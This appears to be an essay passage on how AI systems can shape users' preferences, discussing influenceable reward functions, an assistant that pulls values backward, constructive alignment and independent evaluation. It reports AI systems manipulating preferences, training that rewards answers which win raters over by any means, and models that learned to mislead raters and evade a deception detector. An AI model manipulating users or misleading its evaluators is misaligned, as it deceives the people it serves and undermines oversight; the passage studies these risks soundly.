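Chatbots can change people's opinions for better or worse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

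In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim at if its actions can change people's preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. But seeing one converts him, and from then on he rates each at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three days of conspiracy theories score as follows.

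| Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the first row. Such a system scores higher by annoying Bob for a day if he will be enthusiastic afterwards. They think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons is closer to the last row. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the training rewards answers that win them over by any means.

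Going by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it could also trap him. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back whenever he began to doubt them. Serving people's initial preferences could also push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him to continue, even though he would hate the life.

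They consider five other standards, each of which has a cost.

| What the system should serve | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| The preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on those preferences, and may still push him into a life like Derek's |
| His present preferences, provided they develop just as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, the system may do nothing at all |
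| His preferences about the very next step only | The system is less capable, and may still offer clickbait |
| His considered preferences, such as those he would have without any biases | Someone has to decide what they are, and serving them may still lead him away from them |
| Only what all his possible selves would like at least as much as inaction | Often nothing qualifies except inaction |

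Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob under the first standard, because the benefit starts only on the third day. But it has a reason to show him clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but convert Bob.

All of this assumes that the system knows exactly what each possible Bob would want. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is deciding which preferences should count, not finding out what they are. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different story in which we would reach the opposite verdict. Suppose the system could give Bob swimming lessons, which would terrify him on the first day and delight him from then on. Most of us would want the system to go ahead.

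We should expect this if ratings are evidence of value, because the numbers alone don't show where they came from. Bob likes conspiracy theories because they gave him false beliefs, which undercuts his rating as evidence of their value. But he likes swimming because he has tried it. So we have reason to trust the later Bob about swimming and the earlier Bob about conspiracy theories.

Derek's case is harder. His aversion comes from experience, which on Railton's account is a reason to trust it. But he never expected poetry to make him happy. If Oddie is right, his ambition could be an accurate appearance of something valuable about poetry, and his misery needn't show otherwise, because the ambition and the aversion may be evidence of different things.

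The constitutive reading is less helpful, at least if it counts people's actual desires. On that reading we can't reject one of Derek's desires as inaccurate, so we need a rule for weighing them. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, giving each some weight. Under such a rule, a system could still gain by creating future selves who are easy to satisfy.

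### An assistant that holds its user back

An assistant can affect people's desires even if it only tries to give them what they already want. Tomašev and colleagues model one that keeps a running picture of its user's values. Its advice reflects that picture and pulls her values back towards it. Meanwhile her circumstances change, and she gradually learns from them what would suit her now. If they change at a steady speed *v*, her values eventually trail behind what would suit her by

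*v* × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and *w* is how quickly she learns from her circumstances. The distance between her values and the picture is *v*/λ. These are the results with the paper's usual settings of *v* = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05.

| Strength of the pull (α) | How far she is from what suits her | How far the picture is from her |
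| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

A stronger pull leaves her further from what suits her, but the assistant's picture of her is equally accurate in every row. A developer who checked only whether the assistant understood its user would find nothing wrong. The user would have no reason to complain either, because the assistant would seem to know her well. Faster updating brings her closer to what suits her. With α = 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 reduces the distance from 0.24 to 0.08.

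This is a mathematical model with no data from real users. It assumes that the assistant always pulls people towards their past, whereas a real one might also tell them what has changed. But it shows how a learner could make someone's desires worse evidence of value without creating new desires.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should govern how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences, as well as trying to satisfy the preferences people have. They use "constructive" because they think people form preferences partly through their interactions, including the interactions in which someone asks what they prefer. They suggest five limits on what a system may do in pursuit of a person's well-being:

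- **Coherence.** It shouldn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. One could measure this by comparing the choices that each of these would favour.
- **Later endorsement.** At the end of some period, she shouldn't look back and strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't end up too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
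- **Accurate beliefs.** The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate. For forecasts, one could score her predictions against what happened.
- **Open options.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

Suppose Bob has become a contented conspiracy theorist. His wants, identity and values may all agree, and he is glad about what happened, so he could pass the first two tests. He fails the fourth because his beliefs are false. But that test covers only factual errors, so someone could pass it after a chatbot made her vain without telling her anything false.

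To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran add up the distance from the baseline over time. If a man moves 0.1 further from it each week for four weeks, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1. If he then stays where he is, the total grows by 0.4 every week, so any lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed limit. This would be a strange result if he had learned to love opera. They also cap the distance at each moment and call this a limit on speed, but someone who changes slowly can end up as far away as someone who changes quickly. Neither measure distinguishes a teacher from a propagandist who changes the man's preferences by the same amount.

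Much therefore depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They don't settle how to represent preferences or where to set the limits. Their proposal is a list of things to measure, and they haven't yet tried it on people.

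### Influence that improves the evidence

A shop that gives away cheese samples influences what its customers want, and makes their desires better evidence of which cheeses are good. Suppose that after tasting a cheese, people want it with probability 0.95 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. One person's desire then raises the probability that the cheese is good from 0.5 to 0.90, compared with 0.67 under the earlier figures.

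The sample improves the evidence because it makes people's desires depend more on what the cheese is like. Persuasion that works equally well for any cheese has the opposite effect. So for any influence, we can ask whether it would have worked as well if the thing had been worse. A bookshop could test this with customers who agreed to take part. Its chatbot would describe two sets of books equally warmly, one admired by good critics and the other picked at random. If customers wanted both sets equally, their desires would show only that the warm descriptions worked.

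People often use another test of influence, which is whether the person later endorses it. This test would catch many of the messages that Claude's users regretted sending, but it would miss most of the users who acted on false beliefs, since Sharma and colleagues found that these users usually kept believing them. It can also wrongly count against harmless influence, as when someone blames a good teacher for a career that went badly for other reasons. Later endorsement is most useful as evidence when the person has since heard from people who disagree and has had a chance to see the results.

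Consent matters because people have authority over their own lives, not because it makes their desires better evidence. Suppose a man asks a hypnotist to make him love his job, and it works. He has a right to do this, and nobody has wronged him, but his love for the job is no evidence that the job is good. A child who never agreed to learn to read may come to love books, and her love of them is good evidence of their value.

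Transparency helps when desires are used as evidence of value, because someone who knows about an influence can allow for it, though she may not manage to. A woman can know why her phone buzzes and still reach for it, and the people who asked Claude to judge their partners knew they were talking to a chatbot. Even when someone can't allow for the influence herself, an observer with a record of what the system told her can give the resulting desire less weight as evidence.

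### Keeping some evidence independent

The obvious safeguard is to collect judgements from people the system hasn't influenced. A developer could withhold an assistant from a randomly chosen group and compare what they want with what its users want. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the American elections of 2018. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Such a comparison can measure how much a system changes people, but it can't establish which group's desires are the better guide. It also becomes less useful as the system spreads, because people who don't use the system talk to people who do.

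Using new raters doesn't by itself prevent undeserved approval. Wen and colleagues never showed a rater the same question twice, and didn't tell raters whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Reading the answers still misled them. The correct answers to those questions came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit and without seeing the model's arguments. To get independent judgements, developers need people who work out their own answer before they see the system's.

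Giving raters unlimited time to judge the training data didn't solve the problem either. The reward in the second row of Wen and colleagues' results was based on such raters' verdicts, and it produced the largest rise in errors. Training maximised the score from a reward model that imitated those verdicts, and the model could have weaknesses that the raters didn't.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

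A learner can also measure its own influence by leaving some options out of its recommendations at random and comparing how often people want them with and without a recommendation. In the example at the start of this section, a desire for an option the learner had never recommended would still double the odds that the option was good, so a few such desires would be stronger evidence than dozens of desires for recommended options. If people's desires change after they see its recommendations, the learner should assume it partly caused the change until it has more evidence.

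None of these experiments trained a model on judgements from uninfluenced people, so they don't show how much that would help. Such judgements also go out of date. If a developer surveyed people before releasing an assistant and relied on the survey for years, it would hold them to their old preferences, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model. The developer would need to keep finding people who had formed their current desires without much influence from the assistant, and there would be fewer of them as the assistant became more popular.
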